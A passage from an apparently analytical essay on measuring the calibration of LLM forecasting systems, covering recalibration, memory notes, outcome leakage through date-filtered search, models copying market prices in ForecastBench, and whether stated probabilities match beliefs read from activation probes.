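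Recalibration did help a stripped-down version of Murphy's system, with no search or data tools. It scored 59.8 on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Adding the base rate for each source and type of question to the prompt lowered the score to 51.9, which suggests that the model relied too much on a number that wasn't specific to the question. Recalibration then recovered 5.0 points. Murphy's version of Platt scaling adjusts forecasts separately for each source, so it can turn a raw 20% into 5% for a source where events are rare and 30% for one where they are common. These adjustments add new information and can also improve discrimination.

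### The same model with a memory

*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a forecasting agent notes from its earlier forecasts without changing the model's weights. After each week's questions resolve, the agent reconsiders them knowing the outcomes and compares its new reasoning with the original. It then writes general lessons for each type of question. Some lessons are about evidence, such as that an app's recent movement in the rankings predicts next week's ranking better than a famous brand does. Others are about confidence, such as how cautious to be when the evidence conflicts. The agent reads the relevant lessons before it forecasts a new question of that type.

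The researchers tested two models on four weeks of questions from each of two benchmarks, Prophet Arena and FutureX:

| Model and benchmark | ECE without → with memory | Brier score without → with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.114 → 0.077 | 0.150 → 0.075 |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.263 → 0.195 | 0.241 → 0.187 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.106 → 0.090 | 0.202 → 0.118 |
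| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.299 → 0.198 | 0.266 → 0.216 |

Some questions have more than two possible answers, so this ECE compares the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right. The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the answers.

The calibration gains were less steady than the averages suggest. On Prophet Arena, most of GPT-5-mini's improvement came in the second week, when ECE fell from 0.191 to 0.064. In the third week it was 0.100 without memory and 0.101 with it. The researchers also used the first week to choose how many times to revise the notes, so that week isn't an independent test. The results from six additional weeks of FutureX are more convincing, because the memory lowered GPT-5-mini's ECE in every one, from 0.218 to 0.161 on average.

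With only the memory's notes about confidence, GPT-5-mini's ECE on the original FutureX weeks fell from 0.263 to 0.209. With only the notes about evidence, it fell to 0.220. So advice on what to look at improved calibration nearly as much as advice on how confident to be.

Like recalibration, the memory uses feedback from resolved questions. Foster and Hart's onlooker uses this feedback to replace one number with another, while ForecastCompass turns it into written advice that the model has to apply. ForecastCompass's gains show that a model's calibration can change while its weights stay fixed. However, these gains are on types of question for which the agent has notes, and after a year of forecasting app rankings and sports, it would have no notes about tax law.

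### Leakage through search

Waiting for questions to resolve takes months, so researchers often test models on questions that have already resolved and set the search engine to return only pages from before a certain date. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways the outcome can still reach the forecaster. In parametric leakage it is in the model's weights, and in feature leakage it is in the material supplied for the forecast. A knowledge cutoff earlier than the events protects against parametric leakage but not against a web page that reports what happened.

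Date filters are unreliable because websites update old pages without changing their dates, show current headlines beside old articles, or give the search engine a wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. The top result had the wrong date and contained later information. The second explained how the Electoral College works, a topic that became an obvious match for that date only after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6th, 2021. A search for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 prominently showed results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous during the COVID-19 pandemic.

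Checking pages individually cannot catch information leaked through search rankings. Even if every page is old, today's search engine ranks them using what people have since found important. A forecaster replaying 2018 would see a virology institute near the top of the results and could infer that it later became important. Deleting pages that were later updated may also remove evidence for the wrong outcome, which a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh.

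Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measure how much leaked information affects a forecast. They split the model's written reasoning into single claims and find the earliest date on which each claim was publicly knowable. A claim has leaked if that date is later than the forecast date. They then estimate each claim's influence by showing the model different subsets of the claims and recording how much the prediction score changes, on average, when that claim is added. This average is the claim's Shapley value, φ. The leakage rate is

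Σ |φ| over leaked claims / Σ |φ| over all claims

If three claims have influences of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 on the forecast and only the second has leaked, the leakage rate is 0.15 / 0.50, or 30%. A leaked claim with no influence adds nothing to the rate. The method can overstate leakage because it dates a vague reference to "2023" to the last day of that year, which can make claims that haven't leaked look as if they have. It can also understate leakage because it misses any leaked knowledge that affects the answer without appearing in the written reasoning.

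The researchers tested three models on 1,942 older questions and defined accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score. Their "checked search" system looks for leaked claims, searches again if it finds any, and bases its final forecast only on claims that pass the check.

| Model | Accuracy: no search / date-filtered search / checked search | Leakage rate: no search / date-filtered search / checked search |
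|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.5% / 85.4% / 83.9% | 5.2% / 13.1% / 1.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 86.8% / 87.8% / 87.4% | 2.7% / 8.9% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.9% / 84.2% / 83.9% | 1.0% / 4.7% / 0.8% |

Date-filtered search raised accuracy by 0.3 to 4.9 percentage points and multiplied the leakage rate by 2.5 to 4.7. For Qwen, 3.4 of the 4.9 points remained after the checks, so most of the benefit seems legitimate. Claude's much smaller gain disappeared. These comparisons aren't exact, since checked search also runs new queries.

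These older questions had all resolved before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so some leakage came from the weights. On another 827 questions that resolved after every cutoff, the leakage rate was at most 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search. Nearly all of the leakage with search must therefore have come from the retrieved pages.

Other researchers report much lower leakage rates for their own systems, but they count different things. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of all search results contain some later information. If each forecast drew on 20 results, and leaks were independent, about 28% of forecasts would involve at least one leak. In practice leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the share smaller. Kevin Murphy's agent has four layers of defence, including a model that screens the results, and an audit still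 found 1.5% leakage.

### When a leak looks like calibration

Suppose a system is overconfident by 15 percentage points on every question it really has to forecast. In a replay of 100 questions, the search engine reveals 30 of the outcomes, and the system correctly assigns 98% to each of them. Its ECE drops from 0.15 to about 0.11 because the leaked questions have an error of only 0.02. Its most confident answers also look excellent, since every answer with 98% confidence is right. That confidence is reasonable given what the system has read, but it doesn't show how the system behaves when the answer isn't available.

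ForecastCompass comes close to testing this deliberately. To create material for the notes, Chang and colleagues let the agent without memory see evidence from after each question had resolved. GPT-5-mini's ECE fell from 0.114 to 0.079 on Prophet Arena and from 0.263 to 0.209 on FutureX. The researchers never treat these as real forecasts, but a replay that leaked such evidence would produce similar scores.

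Smaller leaks can have the opposite effect on calibration while still improving accuracy. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome. This multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)², so moving the forecast halfway removes 75% of it. They developed this for leaks through training data, but the algebra is the same for leaks through search.

For example, a calibrated forecaster gives 60% to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen. If leaked information moves each forecast halfway towards the outcome, the forecasts become 80% for the events that happen and 30% for the rest. The Brier score improves from 0.24 to 0.06, but the ECE worsens from 0 to 0.24. The forecaster now appears too cautious, because all the events given 80% happen and none of those given 30% do. An engineer who trusted this replay would fit a formula that pushes forecasts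 towards 0% and 100%. In live use, with no leaks, that formula could turn a well-calibrated 60% into nearly 100%.

Live tests such as the ForecastBench tournament and the Metaculus Cup don't have this problem, but they let the system find other people's forecasts, including market prices.

### The system's calibration or the model's

All this suggests that a forecasting system's score reflects the calibration of the whole system, so it can't by itself support conclusions about the model. For example, the same GPT-5-mini had an ECE of 0.263 without notes and 0.195 with them. In forecasting numerical series, the language model may not even help. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which removing the language model from several systems left their accuracy unchanged or improved it.

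One can argue, however, that retrieval changes only the evidence. A doctor who orders a blood test before estimating the chance of a disease still has to decide how much the result should change the estimate. If a model does this well with news, the same disposition could help it with statutes or medical papers. And a model that knows nothing about this month's events can't give informative forecasts about them, so testing it without documents may reveal more about its ignorance than its judgment.

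Good calibration on forecasting questions could come from the model weighing evidence well or from good retrieval and post-processing around it. These explanations predict different results, so I think it takes a test, rather than argument, to decide between them.

 The test is to put the same questions to the same model under a series of conditions, each of which adds one thing:

| Condition | What it adds | What it would mean if good calibration first appeared here |
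|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The wording of the question only | The model's stated probabilities are calibrated on these questions, however little it knows |
| Fixed documents | The same set of documents for every run | The model weighs evidence well but misjudges what it knows without it |
| Live search | The model's own choice of queries | Calibration depends on finding the right evidence, which takes both the model and the search engine |
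| Averaging | Several runs combined | Single answers aren't calibrated, and a chatbot's user normally gets a single answer |
| Recalibration | A formula fitted to past outcomes | Calibration comes from the formula, and anyone who uses the model without it loses it |

The test would need unresolved questions, so that live search can't leak the outcomes, and enough of them to keep the noise in the ECE small. It would also need to report discrimination at every stage. If documents improve discrimination while calibration stays good, the model is using evidence roughly in proportion to its strength. If calibration is good without documents and gets worse with them, the model overreacts to what it reads, as in the tariff example.

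Kevin Murphy's experiments come close to this design. He ran the model Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 replayed ForecastBench questions, some with several resolution dates. Each of these scores on the Brier Index comes from five runs combined, without market prices or recalibration:

| Condition | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| No search or tools | 67.8 | 59.8 |
| Five searches at once, then reasoning | 78.7 | 51.9 |
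| Search and data tools, one step at a time | 77.1 | 61.8 |

Search made a large difference on market questions, and it hardly mattered whether the model searched all at once or step by step. On dataset questions, the model did worse with five searches at once than with no search, and only slightly better than if it had answered 50% every time. Combining five runs instead of using one improved the overall index by 1.2 points. Because the index is based on the Brier score, it can't show how much of any of these changes came from calibration.

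The lack of any significant gain from recalibration is better evidence for the disposition view. Platt scaling should have improved the full agent's forecasts if they had been consistently too extreme or too cautious, so they were probably close to calibrated already, at least after five runs were combined. But the model without tools did much worse after Murphy added base rates to the prompt. This is evidence against the disposition view, because a forecaster who weighs evidence well shouldn't do much worse after learning a relevant base rate.

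Murphy also changed the model while keeping the system the same. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the weaker Kimi model worsened the score by 3.0 points. Keeping Gemini but removing the structured notes, in which it records its current probability and the evidence for and against, worsened the score by the same amount.

Which condition matters most depends on how the model will be used. The closed-book condition is the relevant one for a chatbot that answers a tax question from memory. In the Polymarket test, Claude Opus was typically off by about 11 percentage points in that condition. Fixed documents are a closer match for an assistant that reads the statute first. Researchers could make that condition more demanding by including the same wire report five times under different headlines. A model that weighs evidence well should give about the same probability as it does after reading the report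 once.

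## Forecasts copied from a market price

A market price is already a probability, unlike most documents that a forecasting system might find. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 36 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 36%. A forecaster who reads that dockworkers have voted to strike must still judge whether they will walk out, but one who sees the market price can write "36%" without reading the question.

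A model that copies market prices matches the market's discrimination as well as its calibration, so it can score well on both. A check for leakage wouldn't catch the copying either, since the price was public before the outcome.

A model that copies market prices also copies their errors. Bettors often overpay for long shots, for example, so events priced at 5% may happen less than 5% of the time. In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a preprint by developers of forecasting systems, Vaticinus Research (2026) refitted one set of prices to the outcomes, which improved the Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047. If that whole gain came from removing calibration error, the prices typically missed the observed frequencies by 9 or 10 percentage points, though this estimate is noisy.

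### Freeze values in ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the benchmark supplies these prices. One market question is whether Cavendish bananas will fall below half of world banana exports before 2035. One dataset question is whether the temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, will be higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. Entrants give one forecast for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates between a week and ten years ahead.

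The organisers build each question set ten days before the forecasts are due and record a "freeze value" for every question. For a market question, this is the platform's current price or crowd forecast, which a forecaster can use directly as an answer. For the Abbeville question, it was a temperature of 17.95°C, and a forecaster still had to work out whether that was warm for the season.

The original scoring also favoured copying, because Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast. If the price is 60% at the freeze and 62% a month later, a forecaster who copied the 60% has a squared error of 0.0004, while one who said 85% has an error of 0.0529, even if the event eventually happens. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes some AI systems as "copying the answer key". That is nearly accurate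 for unresolved questions scored this way, but it is an exaggeration for questions scored against the real outcome, because markets can be wrong.

Under the 2024 rules, an entrant that left a market question blank was assigned the crowd forecast from the due date. A dummy entrant that left every question blank had a Brier score of 0.073 on market questions, while the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.074. No language model among the paper's fifty best entries scored better than 0.095.

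### The same models with and without the price

ForecastBench runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, once with the freeze value in the prompt and once without. In the 2024 paper, including the price improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Brier score on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.137 to 0.095. That comparison used only 76 market questions.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post with published code, covers far more data: 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. It reports these scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better:

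| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The price shown to forecasters, copied unchanged | 70.93 |
| The price on the due date, copied unchanged | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

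Dominus calculated the two copying scores by converting Brier scores with the Index's formula, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026) introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Across all the market questions, the due-date price had a Brier score of about 0.0769, which converts to 72.26 on the Index. On the questions with both prices available, the older price's Brier score was 0.0076 higher, and so worse. Adding that difference to 0.0769 gives 0.0845, which converts to 70.93.

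The gap of more than 16 points between the models with and without the price is harder to confirm. It corresponds to a Brier improvement of about 0.13, several times the gains for Claude and GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 paper. Vaticinus Research compared 46 pairs of runs from the same 2024 round and found a median improvement of 0.033 across 17 models. Dominus used 30 runs and doesn't explain why its effect was so much larger. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, since the price helped in 29 of Dominus's 30 runs and for all 17 models in the Vaticinus preprint.

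Language models can score higher than 51.5 without a market price. In Kevin Murphy's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.8 on replayed market questions with no price and no search, though the two scores aren't directly comparable because the questions were different.

Even when given the market price, ForecastBench's own models typically did worse than if they had repeated it. Their median score of 68.1 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.102, which is 0.017 worse than copying the price. If the price was well calibrated and the models had no information that the traders lacked, changing the price worsens the expected Brier score by the square of the change. A difference of 0.017 therefore implies that the models typically moved about 13 percentage points away from the price.

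On a single question, the Brier Index equals 100 × (1 − |p − y|), so a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely gets the best expected score by answering 100%. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the Index was strictly proper, then withdrew the claim. The Index still ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score it is calculated from.

The Index also can't track a forecaster over time. ForecastBench first calculates how much a forecaster's Brier score differs from the market's on the same questions. It then adds the market's average score on the whole pool and converts the total to the Index. According to Dominus, newer questions were harder for the market, which lowered the superforecasters' Index from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, even though they hadn't made a new forecast since 2024 and their lead over the market in Brier points hadn't changed.

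### Whether anyone beats the price

Dominus tested 527 entries that each had at least fifty resolved market questions. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate.

The test uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so the post isn't quite right to say that entrants lost to the price they "were handed". An entrant that copied the older price exactly would lose by about 0.008 in Brier score on average. A simpler count avoids this problem by using the older price. Of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than 70.93, the score for copying that price, though this count doesn't allow for chance.

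Two entries, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017), did beat the market before the correction. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high score on the same leaderboard. The test uses largely the same results that got Cassi chosen, so any luck that raised its score would also lower its p-value.

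Vaticinus Research also finds that the superforecasters beat the price. On 56 questions, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.087, against 0.131 for the price. Dominus reports 0.083 against 0.100 on 57 questions. The two analyses may use prices from different dates, but the superforecasters did better than the price in both. Each analysis covers a small set of questions from a single round.

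### Evidence that models copy

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, who organise the benchmark, report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. This is the best-known evidence of copying, and Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, has since cited it in criticising the benchmark.

The correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, so forecasters who work independently will often agree with the market. If the prices have a standard deviation of 40 points, a forecaster who differs from them randomly, typically by more than 4 points, can still have a correlation of 0.994. The other details are stronger evidence. GPT-4.5 gave the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median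 difference from the price was half a percentage point. It also outperformed the other models on market questions, even though several were newer.

Other entrants' methods are harder to determine. In some anonymous entries among the top thirty, between 40% and 67% of the forecasts were within half a point of a market price. The systems behind these entries could be repeating the prices in their prompts, looking up newer ones, or reaching similar numbers independently. Dominus acknowledges that the resemblance alone can't show which. Good Judgment says it would be surprising if other entrants weren't fetching live prices, but offers no direct evidence.

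A system's written reasoning can provide more direct evidence of copying. In a Financial Times test that Good Judgment summarises, an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as accurately as the market. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. Good Judgment treats this as an example of better judgment, but one correct forecast can't show whether the superforecasters knew more than the market or were overconfident.

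The superforecasters in ForecastBench saw market prices too. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So the AI systems they outperformed in 2024 didn't have access to prices that the superforecasters lacked, and neither did an AI that now matches them.

The organisers also acknowledged in their 2024 paper that the best models all had access to the crowd forecast, and they publish a separate Baseline leaderboard for models without prices or other tools. On market questions, Bastani and colleagues estimate that the best models improved by 0.036 Brier points a year without the price, compared with 0.015 with it. The price hides some of the difference between weak and strong models, because both can copy it. According to Dominus, the institute now plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard, which would make that difference harder to track.

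### Scoring the gain over the price

Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a forecaster improves on the crowd, and giving every system the crowd's forecast openly. The simplest version subtracts the forecaster's Brier score from the market's:

gain = market's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

A forecaster's gain over the market price is the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's. A copier gets zero, and a forecaster who does worse than the price gets a negative score. Vaticinus Research points out that using the gain can't change the ranking of forecasters who answer the same questions, because every score is subtracted from the same number. The gain is still useful because it shows whether a forecaster beat the price, which a Brier score alone doesn't. In ForecastBench's first round, the price had a Brier score of 0.069 and all 130 model entries did worse, so their gains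 were negative. The top entry was a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 entries were given the price.

The preprint therefore fits two formulas, one that predicts outcomes from the price alone and another that also uses the model's forecast. If the forecast contains information missing from the price, the second formula should assign more probability to what actually happened. Any extra input improves the fit a little by chance, so the researchers subtract the improvement they would expect from a useless input.

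Across 25 rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, the models' forecasts in ForecastBench's own runs raised the probability of the actual outcome by about 0.1% on average, in relative terms. The superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 9%, though this figure comes from 23 people in one round. Outside teams' systems, some of which search the web, did slightly better than ForecastBench's own runs, but their advantage disappears if the single best round is left out.

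Neither measure tests a model's calibration. Take A, B and C, the three forecasters who answered the same 100 questions in an earlier example. A gave every event 30%, while C sorted the events as B did but gave more extreme forecasts. Suppose that the market's prices are the same as B's forecasts:

- A has a gain of −0.06, despite being perfectly calibrated.
- C has a gain of −0.02, so it ranks above A despite being overconfident.

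The second measure gives B and C the same score because its formula refits the forecasts to the outcomes, which turns C's 2% and 80% back into 10% and 60%. Vaticinus Research therefore recommends reporting a calibration check alongside this measure.

### The model's own calibration

A model that is shown the market price can look well calibrated even if its own judgment is very poor. Suppose the market gives each of 100 events a 60% chance, and 60 of them happen. A model that isn't shown the price gives each event 90%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30. When it is shown the price, it moves nine-tenths of the way from 90% to 60% and answers 63%. Its ECE falls to 0.03, although its own assessment of the events hasn't improved.

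Neither Dominus nor Vaticinus Research plots calibration for the same model with and without the price, and the headline results in the ForecastBench papers are accuracy scores. Dominus's median of 51.5 allows a rough inference. It corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.235. If fewer than 38% of the questions resolved Yes, always giving the base rate would have scored better, which would mean that the typical model's calibration error without the price was larger than its discrimination. This is plausible, since about 31% of questions resolved Yes in the Polymarket test of Claude Opus, but Dominus doesn't give the share for these questions.

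A model may still draw on human forecasts when the price is left out of the prompt. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question about whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so their forecasts could be in a model's training data. Using newly written questions that no platform has listed would reduce this problem.

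Relying on a price can also be good judgment. Someone who knows that a market is usually accurate, and has no information the traders lack, should forecast close to its price. A model that trusts sources in proportion to their reliability might use a tax guide or a medical review in the same way, and that skill would be useful where no market exists. ForecastBench's paired runs can't distinguish this skill from simple copying, because they only compare forecasts made with a real price to forecasts made without one.

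Researchers could test whether a model copies the market price or weighs it as evidence by varying how trustworthy the price is. They could show the model the same 36% price twice, saying once that thousands of people had traded on it and once that only three had. They could also show it an important news story with a price from before the story came out. A model that weighs the evidence should move further from the price when few people have traded or the price is out of date, while a model that copies the price would answer 36% every time.

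## Whether the stated probability is what the model believes

A model that answers 36% after seeing a market price of 36% may have no other opinion about the event, or it may have one that it left out of its answer. We can't tell which from the stated number alone. Even when the model has no price to copy, its answer may differ from what it believes.

### Four ways to measure a belief

Suppose researchers ask a model whether dockworkers will strike before the end of March. They could get results like these:

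| Measure | Result | Probability it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | The model writes "60%" | 60% |
| Sampled answers | The model answers Yes in 90 of 100 runs | 90% |
| Activations | A small classifier that reads the model's activations outputs 45% | 45% |
| Choices | The model declines a bet that wins $2 if there is a strike and loses $1 if there isn't | Below 33% |

These results could arise without deceit. If a model thinks a strike is 60% likely and must choose between Yes and No, Yes is the better answer every time, so the 90% mostly reflects how reliably the model picks the more likely answer. The classifier may have learned from past questions that this model's forecasts tend to be too high.

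Declining the bet looks more like a contradiction. A bet that wins r dollars or loses one dollar breaks even at a probability of 1/(r + 1). Here r is 2, so the bet breaks even at 33%, and at 60% it would gain 80 cents on average. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that risk aversion could explain reluctance to bet in this kind of case. According to *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents made similar predictions about the tournament's matches but differed sharply in calibration and betting discipline.

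### Whether a model has degrees of belief at all

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences (degrees of belief) to models are generally making literal claims about mental states that help explain behaviour. Keeling and Street find it plausible that such states exist, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them.

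Keeling and Street object to stated probabilities because a model picks its words at random, with some more likely than others, so the number it states is only one of several it could have written. A model trained on human text can also learn to produce sensible numbers without having any confidence to report. Keeling and Street cite a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person.

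Repeating the question brings in a different problem. The user controls a setting called temperature, T, which makes the lottery more or less random. If a model can answer only Yes or No, then

new odds = (odds at T = 1)^(1/T)

so a model that answers Yes 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% at 2. This is the formula for Platt scaling with b = 1/T and c = 1. Its belief presumably hasn't changed, since its weights and the question are the same. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, but they still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should equal the model's confidence in it.

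Researchers can also read the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes" directly. This is the probability of the next word, not of the event, a distinction that *Are language models rational?* (2024) also draws. The model could also answer "sure" or "absolutely". Adding the probabilities of these synonyms helps, but there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of writing "Yes" with a 12% chance of writing "probably". Rewording the question can also change these figures.

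One reply is that a belief is whatever best predicts what a system does. On this view, called interpretationism, it doesn't matter whether the model contains anything resembling a human mental state. Smolin and Wilder test whether models' behaviour is predictable in this way, without trying to settle the philosophical question. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, one to get a probability, two to get a rating or a range, and 13 to get a decision, such as whether to order a test or accept a bet.

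They then looked for a single hidden number, z, that could account for all 16 answers. They assumed that the stated probability varies randomly around z and that the log odds of each decision rise in a straight line with the log odds of z:

log odds of choosing the action = a + b × log odds of z

with b above zero. This follows two conditions from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026): a belief should contain all the relevant information behind a decision, and a higher belief that something is true should make the matching action more likely. If the answers had no common source, estimating z from some of them wouldn't help to predict the rest.

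For highly capable models, the hidden belief z helped a lot in predicting outcomes on a held-out prompt. Given two cases with different outcomes, predictions from z ranked them correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers for the hidden belief instead of one brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance accuracy that the researchers got from all the other answers together.

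Weaker models were less coherent. They often required a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet than when it described the same payoffs as a threshold or as penalties for two kinds of error. The strongest models showed little of this effect, and their decisions came close to the thresholds in their instructions.

I think this is a good reply to the worry that a capable model's stated probability has no bearing on its decisions. If the model wrote 60% but consistently acted as if the chance were 45%, its decision thresholds would come out too high. But the test measures coherence, so a model that was always overconfident in both its numbers and its decisions would pass, and so would one that misrepresented its belief in the same way in all 16 answers.

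### Reading a forecaster's activations

Researchers can get a probability from a model's activations, the numbers computed inside the network, by training a small classifier called a probe on them while the network stays fixed. This internal probability is an appealing check on the stated one because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) did this mainly with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which is the open model Qwen3-8B with extra training in forecasting. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and Eternis, which developed the forecaster. The questions, from the OpenForesight dataset, need a short answer instead of Yes or No. One example is which court will hold a rapper's first hearing on a terrorism charge. Most prompts in the main test include about five news articles. The model reasons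 in writing, answers, and gives the probability that its answer is correct.

The researchers trained the probe on answers to the training questions, each labeled correct or incorrect. They tried every layer of the network and three ways of combining activations across the text, and chose a probe that reads layer 21 late in the model's reasoning. They tested it on 302 new questions with ten runs each, and also trained probes for two general models that had no special training for the task. The table also gives the AUROC, which measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with 0.5 expected from guessing.

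| Model | ECE: stated → probe | AUROC: stated → probe |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 → 0.044 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 → 0.054 | 0.67 → 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 → 0.102 | 0.69 → 0.78 |

The Eternis model was overconfident mostly when it stated high probabilities. Answers to which it assigned a probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

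The same model illustrates Keeling and Street's point about temperature. As the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2, the share of runs that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. The average stated probability stayed near 50% throughout, and accuracy stayed near 37% until the temperature passed 1.6. Anyone who measured the model's confidence by agreement between runs would therefore have concluded that it was much less sure at higher temperatures.

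### Whether the probe finds a belief

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". On this reading, the model has a well-calibrated belief but states a different probability, which would be a serious problem for anyone who treats stated probabilities as honest.

But the probe was fitted to thousands of labelled examples for this purpose, and the model's written answer was not. Recalibrating the stated probabilities on the same examples would change 93% to 70% and 75% to 44%, and would leave their AUROC at 0.76, the same as the probe's. So for the Eternis model, fitting alone could explain the whole improvement in calibration.

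The researchers made this comparison only in mathematics, with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, but the probe discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.93 against 0.87 for the best alternative.

Relabelling can't explain better discrimination, so the GLM results are stronger evidence that activations contain information the stated probability lacks. But GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer in the reasoning that the probe read. After the researchers excluded those runs, the probe's advantage in AUROC shrank to 0.055, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A similar check on GLM-4.5-Air left a clear advantage of 0.11.

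Still, information inside a system isn't necessarily something the system believes. A doctor may see signs of a future heart attack in a patient's cardiogram, but the patient isn't hiding a belief about it. The activations represent the question's topic and wording, so a probe can learn that the model does badly on certain topics even if the model never uses that fact. Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on scrambled labels, and these performed at about chance. That rules out some artefacts, but a probe that learns which topics are hard would also drop to about chance when trained on scrambled labels.

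A better control is to train the same probe on a different model's activations. If a model has private access to its own uncertainty, its own activations should predict its errors better than another model's do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran this test on three models of similar size from different companies, using factual and mathematical questions. On the full test sets, other models' activations generally predicted a model's errors about as well as its own did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for two larger models, Qwen and Llama, each trained to predict whether answers were correct. The two did about equally well on Qwen's answers, and about equally well on Llama's.

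Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real difference. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a signal that one model will fail usually predicts the other's failure too. On factual questions that only one model got right, a model's own activations predicted its correctness modestly but consistently better than the other model's activations did. There was no such advantage in mathematics. Forecasting combines remembered facts with reasoning from evidence, so a model's own activations may or may not have an advantage there.

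*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) distinguishes whether a model judges its answer correct from whether the answer is correct. The two usually agree, so a probe trained to detect correct answers may actually detect the model's judgement. When the two clearly disagreed, such probes often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above correct answers that it judged wrong. This supports the idea that probes can read something like a belief. But it makes it harder to claim that a probe's well-calibrated probabilities are the model's beliefs, because a probe that follows the model's judgement should share the model's mistakes.

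Researchers can also change a model's activations and measure the effect on its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models could decline to answer. Changing their activations changed how often they declined, and 67% of that effect went through changes in confidence. An internal confidence signal can therefore help produce a choice, but this doesn't establish that the Eternis probe measures such a signal.

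For the Eternis model, I'd want to see three comparisons:

- **Recalibrated stated probabilities.** Fit them to the same training examples as the probe. If they match its ECE on new questions, the good calibration came from the fitting.
- **Another model's activations.** Have GLM-4.5-Air read the Eternis model's prompts and reasoning, and train a probe on its activations to predict the Eternis model's errors. If this works equally well, the information is available from the text. Qwen3-8B would be a poor choice for this because the Eternis model is a modified copy of it.
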